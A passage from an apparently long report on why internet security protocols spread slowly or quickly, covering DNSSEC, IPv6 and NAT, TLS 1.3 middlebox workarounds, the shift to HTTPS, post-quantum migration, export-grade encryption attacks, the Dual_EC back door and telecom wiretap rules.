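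DNSSEC validation is probably ahead of signing because a few companies can turn on validation for millions of users, whereas each domain has to be signed separately. With RPKI, by contrast, signing got ahead of filtering.

### Adoption thresholds

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) treAts this as a problem of getting started. In its model, which builds on network effects, each potential user adopts once the benefit exceeds the cost, so each has a threshold number of others who must adopt first.

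Suppose ten organisations are considering a new protocol, and each adopter gains 10 for every other organisation that uses it:

| Organisation | Cost | Other adopters needed |
|---|---|---|
| First, second and third | 15 each | 2 |
| Fourth | 25 | 3 |
| Fifth | 35 | 4 |
| Sixth | 45 | 5 |
| Seventh | 55 | 6 |
| Eighth | 65 | 7 |
| Ninth | 75 | 8 |
| Tenth | 85 | 9 |

If all ten adopted, each would gain 90, which is more than adoption would cost any of them. But nobody starts, because the first adopter pays 15 and gains nothing. If a government gives the first organisation a little over 15 and the second a little over 5, both adopt. The third then gains 20 for a cost of 15, so it adopts without a subsidy. The fourth gains 30 for a cost of 25, and so on up to the tenth. A subsidy of just over 20 therefore produces a total gain of 900, for a total adoption cost of 430.

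The process can also stall. If the fourth organisation's cost were 35 instead of 25, it would need four other adopters but would see only three. Adoption would stop there, even though everyone would still be better off if all ten adopted. The protocol's promoters would need to make a second payment, and they might not realise how small it could be.

Source-address filtering doesn't have a threshold of this kind. Suppose each of ten networks would spend 15 on filtering, and its filter would save each of the other nine 10. Everyone would again be better off if all ten filtered. But a network's own filter adds nothing to its own savings, so even after nine have adopted, the tenth does better by not filtering. The other nine have the same reason to stop. A temporary subsidy would therefore work only while it lasted. Someone would have to keep paying for filtering, require it or make it the default.

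Ozment and Schechter's remedies for the starting problem include subsidies, mandates, bundling the protocol with something people already want, and getting a group to adopt it together. A mandate does not have to cover everyone. In 2008, the US government told its agencies to sign their .gov domain names, which created a group of signed names without requiring anything of private companies.

Another remedy is to start with a small group that benefits even if nobody else adopts the protection. Secure Shell (SSH), a program for logging in to distant computers over an encrypted connection, spread this way. A university that installed it on its own machines protected its staff's passwords, whatever the rest of the internet did.

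Subsidies seem to have increased the use of DNSSEC in a few places. The registries for the Netherlands and Sweden gave companies that sell domain names a small discount for each signed name. More than half of .nl names now have signatures, compared with a few percent of .com names. The discount was probably not the only reason, since the Dutch registry also promoted DNSSEC in other ways. But .nl and .com use the same protocol, so the technology is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

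### Does the web need DNSSEC?

Low adoption may also mean that DNSSEC isn't very useful. TLS already protects most web users from a forged DNS answer, and a bank gets this protection without waiting for its customers' resolvers to check DNSSEC signatures. If DNSSEC adds little, many organisations that ignore it are making a sensible choice, and paying them to sign their domains may not make anyone much safer.

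DNSSEC also has costs for other people. Signatures make DNS answers longer, so attackers can use signed domains to get a higher amplification factor.

This objection is convincing for ordinary web browsing but weaker for email, because mail servers often encrypt messages to each other without checking each other's certificates. A forged DNS answer can then send mail to the wrong server without warning. DNSSEC can close this gap by letting a domain publish signed information about the certificate its mail server should have.

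DNSSEC can also protect the DNS lookups that certificate authorities make before they issue a certificate. Since March 2026, industry rules have required them to validate any DNSSEC signatures on the domain's records. A bank that signs its domain therefore makes it harder for a forger to get a certificate in its name, even if none of its customers' resolvers check the signatures.

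## Replacing what is installed: IPv6, new encryption protocols and the encrypted web

RPKI and DNSSEC add signatures to existing protocols without otherwise changing them. Replacing a protocol is harder, because the old and new versions have to share the network until nearly everyone has switched. TCP/IP itself replaced an earlier protocol, but on a network that one government department controlled.

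### The changeover of 1983

The ARPANET's computers first communicated through the Network Control Program (NCP), which graduate students had designed for a single, uniform network. Bucknall and colleagues explain that NCP could not handle the radio and satellite networks the Defense Department was building in the early 1970s, because their packet sizes, delays and failures were too different.

Jon Postel, who edited the network's technical documents, wrote the plan for replacing NCP with TCP/IP. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set January 1, 1983 as the date for a complete switch. Each organisation had to get the new protocols running on its own computers, starting work by January 1, 1982. Until the switch, some machines would run both protocols, and a few relays would pass traffic between machines that had only one.

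The network was small enough for this to be realistic, with 235 computers in May 1982 and 562 in August 1983, according to counts from the period. It also had an owner, the Defense Department, which made TCP/IP its official standard in March 1982. According to the Internet Society (2016), any computer that missed the deadline would lose access to the ARPANET. Vint Cerf later recalled that the managers switched NCP off for one day in mid-1982 and for two days that autumn to show they were serious.

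In *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, a query to a mailing list for internet historians, Bärwolff (2009) inferred from the plan and the progress reports that the change began in early 1982 and finished around the middle of 1983. He questioned the common description of January 1, 1983 as a "flag day", on which everyone changed at once. Some sites asked for more time, but the department cut off NCP anyway.

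Official backing was not enough to repeat this success a few years later. In the 1980s international standards bodies developed a rival to TCP/IP called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which the European Community and the computer makers IBM and DEC endorsed. Bucknall and colleagues blame its failure partly on the committees, which wrote complete specifications before anyone had working software and produced designs too complicated to build reliably. By the early 1990s many of those committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. OSI's sponsors could ask people to buy its products but could not switch TCP/IP off.

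### IPv6 and the trick that made it less urgent

IPv4 uses 32-bit addresses, which allow about 4.3 billion unique addresses. Engineers specified IPv6 in 1995 and revised it in 1998. It uses 128-bit addresses, which raise the limit to about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

A computer that has only IPv4 cannot reply to one that has only IPv6, because an IPv4 packet has no room for a 128-bit address. Any design with longer addresses would have had this problem. A website that adopts IPv6 must therefore keep its IPv4 address or lose every visitor who has only IPv4. Running both adds expense and brings little benefit, since visitors who have IPv6 can almost always reach the site over IPv4 as well.

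Meanwhile, network operators found a cheaper way to cope with the shortage. With network address translation (NAT), which engineers described in 1994, many devices share one public address. Suppose a laptop and a phone in the same house open the same website:

1. The home router has given each device a private address that works only inside the house.
2. When the laptop sends a packet, the router replaces the private address with the household's public one. It also replaces the port number, which shows which connection a packet belongs to, with a free one such as 40,001. It records the swap in a table.
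3. The phone's connection gets port 40,002.
4. When a reply arrives for port 40,001, the router looks up the entry and forwards the packet to the laptop.

Internet providers can do the same for whole neighbourhoods. There are 65,536 port numbers, of which 1,024 are reserved. If a provider allows each customer 1,000 ports, it can put 64 customers behind one address.

NAT worked as soon as a single household or provider installed it, whereas IPv6 offered its full benefit only after everyone had moved. So each network short of addresses had a good reason to choose NAT, and each one that did reduced the pressure to adopt IPv6. Some of NAT's drawbacks affect people who didn't choose it. Computers outside a home network can't start a connection to one inside without a workaround, which makes calling apps and online games harder to build. An investigator who traces an attack to a shared address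 may find dozens of customers using it.

By Google's count, fewer than 1% of its users had IPv6 in 2012, although the standard was published in 1998. Bucknall and colleagues' figure for October 2026, about half, also comes from Google. Much of the growth came from large mobile carriers, which had too few IPv4 addresses for their phones. They can run IPv6 inside their networks and translate traffic to IPv4 at the border for websites that lack IPv6. Apple helped in 2016 by requiring every new iPhone app to work on IPv6-only networks.

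The slow spread of IPv6 did less harm to security than one might expect from its early standards, which required every machine to support IPsec, a method of encrypting packets at the IP layer. IPsec also runs on IPv4, a machine can support it without using it, and in 2011 the standards body reduced the requirement to a recommendation.

### Equipment in the middle

An upgrade to an existing protocol can fail even when the browser and the website both support it. Many companies, schools and mobile carriers pass traffic through middleboxes, such as firewalls, virus scanners and filters. These are programmed to recognise normal traffic and may block anything that looks unfamiliar.

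Browser makers ran into this with TLS 1.3, a thorough revision of the protocol behind HTTPS, and the trouble started with servers. Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, written for Cloudflare, that a browser opens each connection by giving the newest version it supports, and the server should reply with the newest version they share. A server that supports only TLS 1.0 should answer "1.0" to a browser that offers 1.2. When browsers introduced TLS 1.2, some servers closed the connection instead.

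Browser makers could not break those websites, and they had already waited a year for the owners to fix them. So they made browsers retry each failed connection with successively older protocol versions, down to SSL 3.0 from the 1990s. This kept the websites working, but a browser cannot distinguish a faulty server from an attacker who is interrupting the connection. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that exposes data sent over SSL 3.0. Hardly anyone still used that version, but an attacker could force browsers back to it by making newer connections fail. Browser makers quickly dropped SSL 3.0. Once most of the faulty servers had disappeared, Firefox (in 2015) and Chrome (in 2016) stopped retrying with older versions.

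The TLS 1.3 designers tested a new version number but abandoned it after more than 3% of servers dropped the connection. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 now gives its version as TLS 1.2 and lists the versions it really supports in an optional field, which older servers ignore.

That solved the problem with servers, but in early 2017 the browser makers found that connections were still failing, even to websites that handled TLS 1.3 correctly. For some users, TLS 1.3 failed on every site. This happened because the designers had removed several fields that no longer did anything, and some middleboxes refused connections without them.

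*Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017), an October message to the protocol's designers, offered two options. Browsers could go back to retrying with TLS 1.2, or the designers could make TLS 1.3 look more like TLS 1.2. The designers chose the second option and put the useless fields back. Rescorla called the changes "a bit annoying but basically superficial", since the encryption stayed the same.

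The table shows the share of connections, or of users in the last row, that failed in each test.

| Test in 2017 | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 without disguise | TLS 1.3 with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome to Gmail, early in the year | 1.7% | 7.7% | |
| Firefox to Cloudflare, early in the year | 2.2% | 3.9% | |
| Chrome, late in the year | 1.4% | | 1.2% |
| Firefox to Gmail, November and December | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

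The last row is the best evidence, and comes from Rescorla's *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (2017). About 160,000 copies of Firefox each tried all three versions five times, in shuffled order, so differences between networks could not explain the result. A version counted as working if any of its five attempts succeeded. The disguise removed almost all of the problem. A second Firefox test, reported in *More compatibility measurement results*, found a much smaller gap, with 5.0% failing without the disguise and 4.8% with it. That test used a later draft of the protocol and a smaller group of users, many of them in countries that block a lot of traffic anyway.

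For a browser with a billion users, a gap of 1.3 percentage points would mean failures for another 13 million people. They would conclude that the browser was broken, and many would install a different one.

Browser makers also had to track down individual products. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) names a Cisco firewall that copied parts of the browser's message it didn't understand, and some Canon printers whose settings page stopped loading. The printers' software library had assigned the number 40 to an experimental feature that some researchers link to a suspected NSA backdoor, and TLS 1.3 used the same number for something else. Benjamin noted that printer owners rarely install updates.

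Some of the protection in TLS 1.3 had to wait for firewall updates. The protocol includes a check that detects attackers who force a connection down to an older version, but the check broke connections through certain firewalls. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, listed the minimum software versions that owners of Cisco and Palo Alto Networks firewalls needed before it could remove its workaround for the problem.

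Once the disguise worked, TLS 1.3 was adopted quickly. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most internet standards, finished it in August 2018. According to the IETF, people used TLS 1.3 more in its first five months than they had used TLS 1.2 in its first five years. A year after publication, Chrome used it for 30% of connections. Facebook, which controls both its apps and its servers, had already passed 50% when the standard was published.

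### Keeping protocols changeable

TLS became hard to change by accident. Its version number was supposed to change, but it did so rarely enough that programmers could treat it as fixed and see no errors. According to Sullivan, the Google engineer Adam Langley compared such a feature to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door.

David Benjamin's remedy is called GREASE. The browser adds random, meaningless values to the lists it sends, such as encryption methods that don't exist. A correct server ignores them, but a faulty one closes the connection, so its maker can find the fault during testing, when it is still easy to fix. GREASE mainly helps with servers, and it can't catch a fault that only one particular value triggers, such as the one in the Canon printers.

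TCP sends its control data, such as packet numbers, in readable form, so middleboxes can inspect it and come to depend on it. QUIC, a newer protocol that does the work of both TCP and TLS, prevents most of this by encrypting nearly all of that data. Google began using QUIC in the early 2010s, and the IETF standardised it in 2021. Its designers had learned that even a tiny change could cause trouble when Google changed a single bit in the part of the packet that was still readable, and users behind one company's firewalls suffered heavy packet loss.

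QUIC travels inside UDP packets, which most networks already let through. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that 4.4% of the devices playing its videos could not use QUIC, mostly in corporate networks. Those devices use TCP instead, so their owners notice nothing. Encrypting control data hides it from network managers, who have legitimate reasons to look at it when they are diagnosing faults.

### How the web became encrypted

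The change from HTTP to HTTPS is the best counterexample to the claim that early insecurity is permanent, though it took about twenty years longer than the technology required.

Netscape, an early browser maker, developed the encryption now known as TLS in the mid-1990s, mainly for the web. The IETF adopted it under that name in 1999 and documented HTTPS in 2000. Bucknall and colleagues report that HTTPS was then used mostly for payments, where the card industry's rules required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS.

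Network effects explain little of this delay. Browsers supported HTTPS from the start, so a site that turned it on protected its visitors immediately, whatever other sites did. But the owner had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it, which one study called "notoriously difficult". If someone stole a visitor's password on a café's wireless network, the visitor bore most of the loss. Sites that relied on advertising also had a coordination problem. Browsers restrict unencrypted material on an encrypted page, so a newspaper had to wait until its advertisers had moved to HTTPS.

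Free certificates removed the direct cost. Cloudflare began giving them to its customers in 2014. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority whose founders came from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, opened to everyone in December 2015. Let's Encrypt also automated the work. A program on the web server requests the certificate, completes the usual check that the applicant controls the domain name, and installs it. The program also renews certificates, which would be tedious to do by hand because they last only 90 days.

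Governments and browser makers pushed websites to adopt HTTPS around the same time. In 2015 the White House told federal agencies to support HTTPS on all their public websites by the end of 2016. In January 2017 Chrome began labeling HTTP pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages.

Let's Encrypt's reports, which use data from Firefox, show how quickly the share of pages that people loaded over HTTPS rose:

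| Date | Pages loaded over HTTPS in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Late 2015 | under 40% |
| Start of 2017 | 46% |
| End of 2017 | 67% |
| End of 2018 | 77% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

Google's figures for Chrome are higher. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* gives 95 to 99% for 2020, followed by a plateau. The two browsers have different users and their figures are calculated differently, so the figures can't be combined into one series.

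### Which cause mattered most?

Bucknall and colleagues credit free certificates, browser warnings and the federal mandate without separating their effects, but the dates help a little. Two thirds of page loads in Firefox were already encrypted by the end of 2017, half a year before Chrome labelled every HTTP page, so the general label can't have caused most of the rise. Google had announced its plans in 2016, though, and some site owners probably acted early. Growth was also slower in 2018 (10 percentage points) than in 2017 (21). The federal mandate applied to only a tiny part of the web, so its direct effect must have been small.

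The contribution of free certificates is harder to estimate. Page loads mostly reflect very large websites, which could always afford a certificate. Several switched to encryption for other reasons. In 2010 a free program called Firesheep let anyone hijack other people's logins on an open wireless network, and in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much traffic the NSA was collecting. Free certificates should have had their greatest effect on small sites, which account for very few page loads. A convincing test would compare sites that differed in size but faced the same browser warnings, or track sites with and without password forms before and after January 2017.

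The order of events suggests that the measures depended on each other. If Google had labelled every HTTP page "Not secure" in 2010, it would have been telling millions of hobbyists to buy a certificate that was expensive and difficult to install. After 2015 they could get one for free. As more sites moved to HTTPS, warnings became rarer, so browser makers could make them harder to ignore without annoying people.

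Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that from October 2026 Chrome would ask for the user's permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS. Chrome's earlier label for HTTP sites appeared only after the page had loaded, when an attacker might already have tampered with it, and could not appear at all when a site used HTTP for a split second before redirecting to HTTPS.

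The prompt is now the default for everyone. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users never see it in a given week, and fewer than 1% see it three or more times. Chrome does not show it for a home router's settings page or a company's internal site, because these can't get a public certificate. An attacker would usually need to be on the same local network to interfere with them.

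### Quantum-resistant encryption as a live test

The web is now replacing its encryption again, and the same forces are shaping the change. Today's public-key methods rely on mathematical problems that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve, though nobody has built one. The largest number that a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). But estimates of how large a machine is needed have been falling. Cloudflare (2026) cites a March 2026 estimate by the company Oratomic that about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve method.

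The migration to quantum-resistant cryptography has two parts, with very different incentives. The first changes how a browser and server agree on a secret key. An eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, so this change protects people today. The second replaces the signatures that prove a website's identity. A browser checks these when it connects, so a forger with a quantum computer in 2035 can't impersonate a bank in a connection made in 2026. New website signatures therefore protect nobody until such a computer exists, but they have to be in place by then.

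The first part has moved quickly. Browser and server run an established elliptic-curve method alongside a new one called ML-KEM and combine the results, so an attacker has to break both. Cloudflare turned this on for all its customers' websites in 2022, and use grew as browser makers enabled it. The protected share of traffic rose from 29% at the start of 2025 to 52% by early December, according to BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks* (2025). The share of human traffic protected passed 65% by April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, protection now covers 73% of the connections people make with browsers.

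These figures cover only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from its customer's own server, and only 18% of those servers support the new method. A handful of browser makers decide what visitors use, while each customer has to update its own server.

#### Signatures

The switch to quantum-resistant signatures is lagging. These signatures are long, and Tom's Hardware puts the data exchanged to set up a fully protected connection at about 15 kilobytes, enough to slow the setup noticeably. Browser makers and Cloudflare plan to use Merkle Tree Certificates instead. A certificate authority arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree, where each branching point holds a short fingerprint of the two items below it, and signs only the top. If the browser already has the signed top, a website can prove that its certificate belongs to the batch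 by sending one fingerprint per level. A batch of a million certificates needs 20 levels (2²⁰ is about a million), so with 32-byte fingerprints the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

Adding new signatures isn't enough, because an attacker who can forge the old ones will still do so. Cloudflare points out that systems must eventually refuse the old methods, but websites can't do this while some visitors have browsers that support only those methods. Cloudflare expects the change to take years, partly because every company depends on suppliers that have to change too.

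Google is already using its control of Chrome to speed up the replacement of older keys. It says in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that from March 15, 2027, the browser will no longer trust certificate authorities' keys that use P-256. Visitors to a site that still depends on one will see a full-page warning. Such keys signed 173.2 million of the 629.3 million certificates issued in November, or 27.5%, according to a count cited in Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026). Google's own certificate authority is among the largest affected. The replacement keys are stronger, but most are not yet quantum-resistant.

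A quarter of the web's certificates have three and a half months to change, but El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas* reports that more than 99% of the affected certificates will expire before the deadline anyway. Most sites have software that renews them, so once the authority starts signing with a different key, the next renewal fixes the problem. Certificates can currently last up to 200 days, and the limit falls to 100 days on the day of the deadline. This installed base replaces itself several times a year, whereas David's typists kept their training for a whole career.

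#### Devices that can't be updated

Long-lived equipment can be harder to upgrade. Many devices check an update's signature against a key built into a chip at the factory. If quantum computers can forge that signature, the owner may have no way to replace the key. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency advises dealing with these devices first and planning to replace hardware. A buyer who chooses the wrong equipment in 2026 may have to keep using it well into the 2030s.

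The NSA issued this advice on December 2, 2026, after AI companies had privately reported discoveries that affect current encryption. The agency has not said which methods are affected. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes a joint statement by three US government bodies that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, the AI company Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and a related signature method. Specialists consider the attack very far from practical, but it is still a good reason to combine old and new methods and to use equipment whose owners can change the method again if the replacement proves weak.

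Official deadlines have moved closer. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that a 2026 executive order brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward by five years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* and IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This': Cloudflare CEO Warns of AI Encryption Risks* (2026) give the British dates, and the IBTimes UK article also reports Cloudflare's new target.

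| Who | What | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must be quantum-resistant | January 1, 2027 |
| Cloudflare | All products and internal systems | 2027, previously 2029 |
| Google | Complete transition | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Complete transition | 2030, previously 2035 |
| UK, systems with high-value data or critical functions | Highest-priority work | January 1, 2031 |
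| UK, large organisations | Complete transition | 2035 |

### Conditions for escape

These cases differ most in who could change the default and in what the first adopters gained.

| Replacement | Who could change the default | Gain for an early adopter | What happened to the old version | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP on the ARPANET | One department | Access to other networks, and no disconnection | Switched off in 1983 | Complete in about 18 months |
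| IPv6 | Thousands of networks and millions of sites | Little, except for networks short of addresses | Still needed, with no end date | About half of Google's users after 28 years |
| TLS 1.3 | A few browser makers and hosting companies | Faster and safer connections | Still available, with a check against forced downgrades | 30% of Chrome's connections after a year |
| HTTPS | Browser makers and each site's owner | Protection for the site's own visitors | Behind a permission prompt since 2026 | Nearly complete after about 25 years |
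| Quantum-resistant key agreement | Browser makers and hosting companies | Protection for traffic recorded today | Runs alongside the new method | 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare |
| Quantum-resistant signatures | Browser makers, certificate authorities and device makers | Almost none yet | Still accepted | Barely begun |

Having a small number of gatekeepers seems to matter most for replacing installed technology quickly. A gatekeeper is a party, such as a browser maker, that can affect a very large number of people by changing a default. TLS 1.3 spread faster than IPv6 because a few companies could update most browsers and many servers. But gatekeepers still have to keep their users. Browser makers put useless fields back into TLS 1.3 because people would have abandoned a browser that failed behind the office firewall.

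Early adopters also need some immediate benefit, which NAT offered and IPv6 mostly didn't. HTTPS shows that a benefit alone isn't enough, since site owners could protect their visitors from the 1990s onwards but few did. Around 2015, automatic tools reduced the work involved by taking over the recurring chore of managing certificates. These tools later allowed Google to retire a quarter of the certificates in use without asking most site owners to do anything. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar approaches for the protocols that connect AI agents to tools.

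A new version of a protocol usually needs a fallback to the old one, because early adopters would otherwise be unable to communicate with anyone who hasn't switched. But attackers can exploit the fallback, as the POODLE attack on SSL 3.0 showed, so someone has to be able to remove it later. The Defense Department cut off NCP, and browser makers dropped SSL 3.0. No one has that power over IPv4, and any website that dropped it today would lose about half of its potential audience.

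Six cases are too few to establish how much each condition contributes, and the conditions look more reliable than they are because they were drawn from the same cases they are supposed to explain. Quantum-resistant encryption is a somewhat fairer test. The earlier cases suggest that key agreement would move quickly and that signatures and embedded devices would lag, which is what has happened so far. However, signatures are also technically harder to replace, which could explain part of the delay even if the incentives were the same.

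Relying on gatekeepers has its own risks. Google can make almost any website change its certificate by announcing a deadline, though no election or treaty gave it that power. People who welcome the use of that power against weak encryption might object to what a browser maker, or a government with influence over one, decides to block next.

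## Early law and institutions: weakened encryption, wiretap access and liability

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export strong encryption, so companies, including browser makers, wrote weak versions that they could sell abroad. Many web servers still accepted those versions in 2015.

### Export-grade encryption

The US government objected to encryption that kept messages secret, but not to encryption that proved who had sent a message or showed that nobody had altered it. Landau (2014), in *Under the Radar*, explains that the government used export controls to slow the spread of encryption that kept messages secret. In 1992 the NSA agreed to faster export approval for products from RSA Data Security, a leading supplier of encryption software, if they used short, 40-bit keys.

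A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a personal computer of the time could find the right one in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years to break a 56-bit key of DES, the government's own published standard.

Export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. Customers wanted encryption built into the systems they bought, and manufacturers disliked selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. Landau says American companies therefore avoided strong encryption. Netscape did release two versions of its browser. Its encryption protocol SSL, the forerunner of TLS, included "export" modes so that both versions could connect to the same websites. These modes used 40-bit keys for the traffic and 512-bit keys for the public-key step, which needs longer keys to be equally secure.

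The government relaxed the rules in the late 1990s, and from January 2000 companies could export strong encryption in most commercial products. Software makers left the export modes in place so that old browsers would keep working.

In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which forced modern browsers to use weak export encryption. An attacker between the browser and the website changes the browser's opening message so that it requests export encryption. A server that still supports it replies with a 512-bit key. The browser never asked for a short key and should refuse it, but a bug in several widely used encryption libraries made browsers accept it. The attacker can then break the key and read the traffic. By 2015, breaking the key took about seven hours on rented computers and cost around $100.

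When researchers announced FREAK, about 37% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export keys. The NSA's website was one of them. Visitors were at risk only if their browsers also had the bug, so attackers could break a smaller share of connections.

A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It used the export version of Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret key, and didn't depend on a browser bug. The server signed its half of the key exchange but not the choice of mode, so a browser could not tell that an attacker had changed its request. About 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number that many servers can share, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about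 a minute.

In these two cases the law caused the weakness, since nobody would have designed a 512-bit mode without the export rules. The weakness seems to have lasted because most website owners never looked at the setting, not because of lock-in. A website could switch off export encryption on its own and lose almost no visitors, because hardly anyone still used a browser that needed it. Browser makers soon repaired the bug and began refusing short keys, which protected people even on websites whose owners did nothing.

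Encryption spread slowly partly because of export rules and partly because, as Landau points out, few customers asked for it. Google did not encrypt Gmail by default until 2010, and the BlackBerry, a phone known for its security, lost its market to less secure phones with more apps.

The US government's campaign to limit encryption also delayed digital signatures, although the government did not object to signatures themselves. In May 1989 NIST, the US standards institute, proposed a signature standard based on the RSA method. The NSA resisted because the same method can encrypt messages, and 21 months of joint meetings produced no standard. NIST approved an NSA design in 1994, after cryptographers had pointed out that its keys were too short.

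A more direct attempt to control encryption failed. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted Clipper, an NSA-designed chip for encrypting phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, and police with a court order could obtain both parts. NIST received 320 comments, almost all hostile. The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper phones to get the market started, but others bought fewer than 8,000. So few people used Clipper that it left nothing for later engineers to remove. The export modes lasted because they were built into software that people wanted for other reasons.

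### A suspected back door in a standard

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random-number generator. In 2006 NIST recommended four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which used two fixed values, P and Q. Anyone who knew a particular mathematical relationship between them could observe some of the generator's output, predict the rest, and work out the keys. That relationship should be impossible to discover in practice, but whoever chose P and Q could have arranged to know it from the start.

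Kostyuk and Landau say there was strong reason to believe that the NSA knew. The government has not confirmed this. Outsiders noticed problems early. The Canadian company Certicom applied in 2005 for a patent covering the back door but did not publicise it. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the output was not properly random. The deadline for comments had passed, but NIST was still editing the standard. In 2007 the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained publicly how a back door could work.

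NIST kept the generator despite a public warning in 2007. In September 2013, newspapers used documents from Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had been weakening encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator, and formally removed it seven months later. The standard was therefore easy to withdraw once the scandal broke.

Products took longer to fix. In December 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper announced it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that the firewalls used Dual_EC, and that in 2012 somebody had replaced Juniper's value of Q with a different one. If the intruder had chosen the new value, he could have decrypted the firewalls' traffic, because the back door in Dual_EC works for whoever chooses Q.

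The trouble with Canon printers during the introduction of TLS 1.3 was also connected to Dual_EC. It came from an experimental feature in the printers' software, which an NSA employee had helped to write. The feature would have revealed more of a random number generator's output, making a Dual_EC back door much easier to exploit. The IETF never made the feature a standard.

NIST recovered its reputation surprisingly quickly. Kostyuk and Landau note that it had worked with academic cryptographers for fifteen years before the scandal, and that researchers outside the United States still largely trust its standards. ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant method that browsers now use, came out of a public NIST competition in which anyone could try to break the candidates.

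### Wiretap access

For most of the twentieth century, police could wiretap a phone by attaching equipment to a wire. Digital switching made this harder, and in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires phone companies to design their networks to allow lawful wiretaps. The FCC extended the law to broadband and internet calling in 2005. Congress also authorised $500 million to compensate companies for modifying older equipment, more help than most operators have received for adding security.

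As a safeguard, section 105 of the law allows a wiretap inside a carrier's switching premises to start only with legal authority and the active involvement of a carrier employee. This protects customers from police who act without authorization, but an intruder who takes over the employee's account can pass the same check.

Such an attack had already happened in Greece, where intruders secretly activated the interception software in Vodafone's switches in 2004 and 2005 and listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. The manufacturer had included the software in a routine upgrade, and Vodafone had not bought the system for managing it.

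In September 2024 the press revealed that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies. An FCC order puts the number at eight or more, while CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* says officials have alleged nine targets, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile. Senator Mark Warner called the intrusion "the worst telecommunications hack in our nation’s history", according to Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025).

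News reports soon claimed that the hackers had reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records, compromised the communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The statement does not establish that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems or used them to listen to calls.

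Other evidence suggests the attackers got in by ordinary means. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) says they exploited publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses". According to CISA, they altered the large routers at the core of carriers' networks to keep their access. CALEA requires carriers to maintain a system that can copy anyone's calls and may reveal whom the police are watching. This probably made the networks more valuable to spies, but repealing the law would not have fixed the routers' security flaws.

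#### What the FCC did next

On January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 already required carriers to protect their whole networks against unlawful interception. According to *Federal Communications Commission* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, the FCC said carriers were unlikely to meet this requirement without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring a second login step and patching known flaws.

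The new FCC leadership cancelled the ruling on November 20, 2025, in a 2–1 vote, calling it unlawful and ineffective. Its legal argument has some force, because Section 105 refers to interception "within its switching premises", and the earlier FCC had turned this into a duty covering every computer a carrier owned without first asking for public comment.

The claim that the ruling was ineffective is harder to accept, because the FCC itself said the hackers used known flaws, and the ruling required carriers to patch such flaws. Carriers had also promised to patch faster and review who had access to their systems. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), three industry groups called the January rules "prescriptive and counterproductive" and said companies needed room to respond quickly. Both sides therefore agreed on much of the work but disagreed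 about whether a regulator should be able to punish a carrier that didn't do it.

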